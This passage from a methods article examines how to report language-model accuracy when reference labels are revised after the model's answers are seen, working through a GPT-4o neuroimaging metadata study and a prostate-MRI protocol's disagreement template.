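Making the original reference primary can also mislead readers. The original labels of MedCalc-Bench make good models look worse than they are, as did the unanimous first-pass labels in Cecil and Freedman's study. The FDA notes in its guidance that scores against a faulty comparison method are biased, and that a new test that is better than an older one will agree poorly with it.

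This is a good objection to presenting the original score as the model's accuracy, but a weaker one to reporting that score first, because errors in the original labels don't make the revised ones right. Nobody could have adjusted the original labels in response to the model's output, so they provide a fixed starting point even when they are poor.

When a comparison method is not good enough to count as a reference standard, the FDA's solution is for companies to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. The calculations are the same, but the new names don't imply that the comparison method is correct. A study with doubtful labels could similarly report the model's agreement with the original annotators and reserve the word "accuracy" for scores on defensible labels. For MedCalc-Bench, blinded physicians could produce these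 labels by recomputing a random sample of the answers.

A revised reference can reasonably be primary if the team met the following conditions:

- It fixed the flagging rule, the definitions and the review procedure before it saw the model's scores.
- Reviewers did not see the model's answers, or they made only changes that anyone can verify, such as adding up two treatment groups.
- They also reviewed a random sample of the agreements, large enough to be informative, and the team weighted the results accordingly.
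- In a comparison with clinicians, the clinicians' disagreements with the labels got the same review as the model's.

The FDA similarly advises companies to construct a new reference standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before they collect any specimens. Blinded relabelling of every case is a simpler way to meet these conditions, if the team has the resources.

Often a team discovers bad labels only after scoring the model. It should still correct them, since other people may use the dataset. But the model's score against the corrected labels is exploratory, and the team needs fresh cases to confirm it.

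### The minimum report for a neuroimaging study

In *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications*, Turner, Appaji and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract details of brain scans from published papers. In one of three tasks, it looked for 12 scanner settings, such as magnetic field strength, in 44 papers. Graduate students labelled nine of the settings and checked each other's work, and the first author added the other three. Two senior authors reviewed all the labels before the team compared them with GPT-4o's answers. Turner and colleagues write that reviewing the disagreements compelled them to "change our conception of our gold standard".

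The table applies the ten items to this task.

| Item | Stated | Omitted or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on both references | 95.6% at first, 97.7% after the review | A score on the final labels; whether the team planned the rescoring |
| Flagging rule | Every mismatch with GPT-4o | |
| Numbers flagged, reviewed and changed | 35 flagged and reviewed; 17 of GPT-4o's answers accepted as correct; 2 human errors found | How many of the 17 led to changed labels |
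| From–to table | Examples | A full table |
| What reviewers saw, and in what order | The sequence of reviews; GPT-4o gave values without reasoning | Whether reviewers knew which answer was GPT-4o's |
| Who they were | Graduate students and senior authors | Who decided each disputed case |
| Reasons for change | Notation, unclear source papers and model errors, with examples | Counts for each reason |
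| Unflagged controls | | Any review of agreements after GPT-4o had run |
| Models | GPT-4o flagged the cases and was the model scored; exact version given | |
| Both label versions | Final labels in a public repository | Whether the earlier labels are there too |

This is more information than many studies give, and it is enough to show why the score rose. Sixteen of the 17 accepted answers involved one notation. Eight papers gave the size of a voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, as "1 mm³ isotropic". The students had copied this text as instructed, while GPT-4o wrote out the three equal dimensions. The other accepted answer was a field strength of 2.89 tesla where the label was 3, and the paper gave both. Nobody had misread anything, and any reader can check these answers, so anchoring is unlikely to explain the rise.

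However, 97.7% is not a score on the final labels. It excludes 17 of the 35 mismatches but still counts the other 18 against GPT-4o. These include a mismatch over a paper that listed "231 × 232" as the voxel size. GPT-4o recorded these numbers as the image matrix, as the team's expert also interpreted them, but the students did not. This seems to be one of the two human errors that the review uncovered. If so, GPT-4o would score slightly higher on the corrected labels.

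The reviewed human labels scored 99.6% (526 of 528). This figure may be too high, because only errors that caused a disagreement with GPT-4o could lower it. But the human reviewers had already found 30 errors before GPT-4o ran, and its answers revealed two more, so there are probably few errors left that the labels and GPT-4o share. Checking a small random sample of the agreements could have tested this.

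The fractions also help readers compare GPT-4o with the people. Turner and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.2% for the students' first labels and 94.7% for the first author's. The text once gives the second figure as 93.9%, but the published count of seven errors in 132 supports 94.7%. GPT-4o's 95.6% has a different denominator, because the team counted each of three settings as three numbers for GPT-4o but as one entry for the people. This makes 792 entries instead of 528. Counted the same way as the people, GPT-4o would have at most 27 mismatches instead of 35, and an accuracy of at least 94.9%. Its lead over the first author before the review may therefore have been only a fraction of a point.

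The other two tasks have fairness problems that a minimum report would have exposed. In one, GPT-4o and student annotators identified the types of scan used in 25 papers, and both scored 97.3%, with two errors each. One of the students' errors was a correct label based on a supplement that GPT-4o had not received. Turner and colleagues say it is unfair to mark this label wrong, but they still count it as an error. Without it, the students would have scored 98.7%. By contrast, they gave GPT-4o a second, higher score to credit its defensible answers on scanner settings.

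In the remaining task, on patients' diagnoses, GPT-4o scored 90.8% and the students 83.3%, but on different papers. The authors set the labels for the students' papers without knowing the students' or GPT-4o's answers. For GPT-4o's papers, they reviewed every disagreement until they had explained it. The two scores therefore rest on reference labels made in different ways, and there is no score for GPT-4o against the labels from before that review.

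The human work on scanner settings took at least 60 hours, while GPT-4o's run took about 15 minutes and cost roughly 90 cents. At that speed and price, more teams will probably use models to find doubtful labels.

### A template for the causes of disagreement

The neuroimaging study explains its disagreements mostly through examples. In *CONTEXT-PCa*, a protocol for a study of AI and prostate MRI, Huang, Yi and colleagues (2026) plan to count theirs. A language model will extract facts such as smoking and family history from patients' records, and two clinically trained annotators will check these facts for a sample of at least 200 patients.

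For 50 of these patients, a third reviewer will decide the cases where the model and the two annotators do not all agree. This reviewer will not see the model's output or the first annotations, and the reviewer's decision will become the reference for those cases. Disagreements between the annotators trigger a review even when the model agrees with one of them, so the model has less influence on which cases the reviewer sees. The reviewer will also check every variable on which the model's F1 is below 0.80.

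The team will fill in one row of this template for each variable.

| Variable | n | Same-model agreement | Between-model agreement | F1 against consensus | Discrepancies by cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | | Source ambiguity: … Annotator error: … Extraction error: … |

The two agreement columns show whether the model gives the same answer twice and whether a second model gives it too. The last column separates extraction errors, annotator errors and source ambiguity, which have different remedies. Huang and colleagues can reduce extraction errors by rewriting the prompt. Annotator errors are faults in the reference. Source ambiguity limits how accurate any method could be, so the team will report it without counting it against the model.

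Most of the examples from the neuroimaging study fit these three categories. GPT-4o made an extraction error when it copied the dimensions of a different scan. The phrase "base resolution = 256" is an ambiguous source, because a reader needs expertise to infer a 256 × 256 matrix from it. But the 16 differences over "isotropic" fit none of the categories, because the paper was clear, both answers were right, and the differences came from the team's instructions on how to record a value. These 16, almost half of the 35 mismatches, would need a fourth category for definitions and formats.

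To serve as a minimum report, the template would also need places for the direction of each change, cases on which the model and both annotators agreed, and the model's F1 on the adjudicated labels. Elsewhere in the protocol, Huang and colleagues plan to use keyword rules to label some scans as negative from the radiologist's report. If they amend those rules, they promise to record the date, the reason and how many labels changed. The same log would work for labels that reviewers change after seeing a model's answer.
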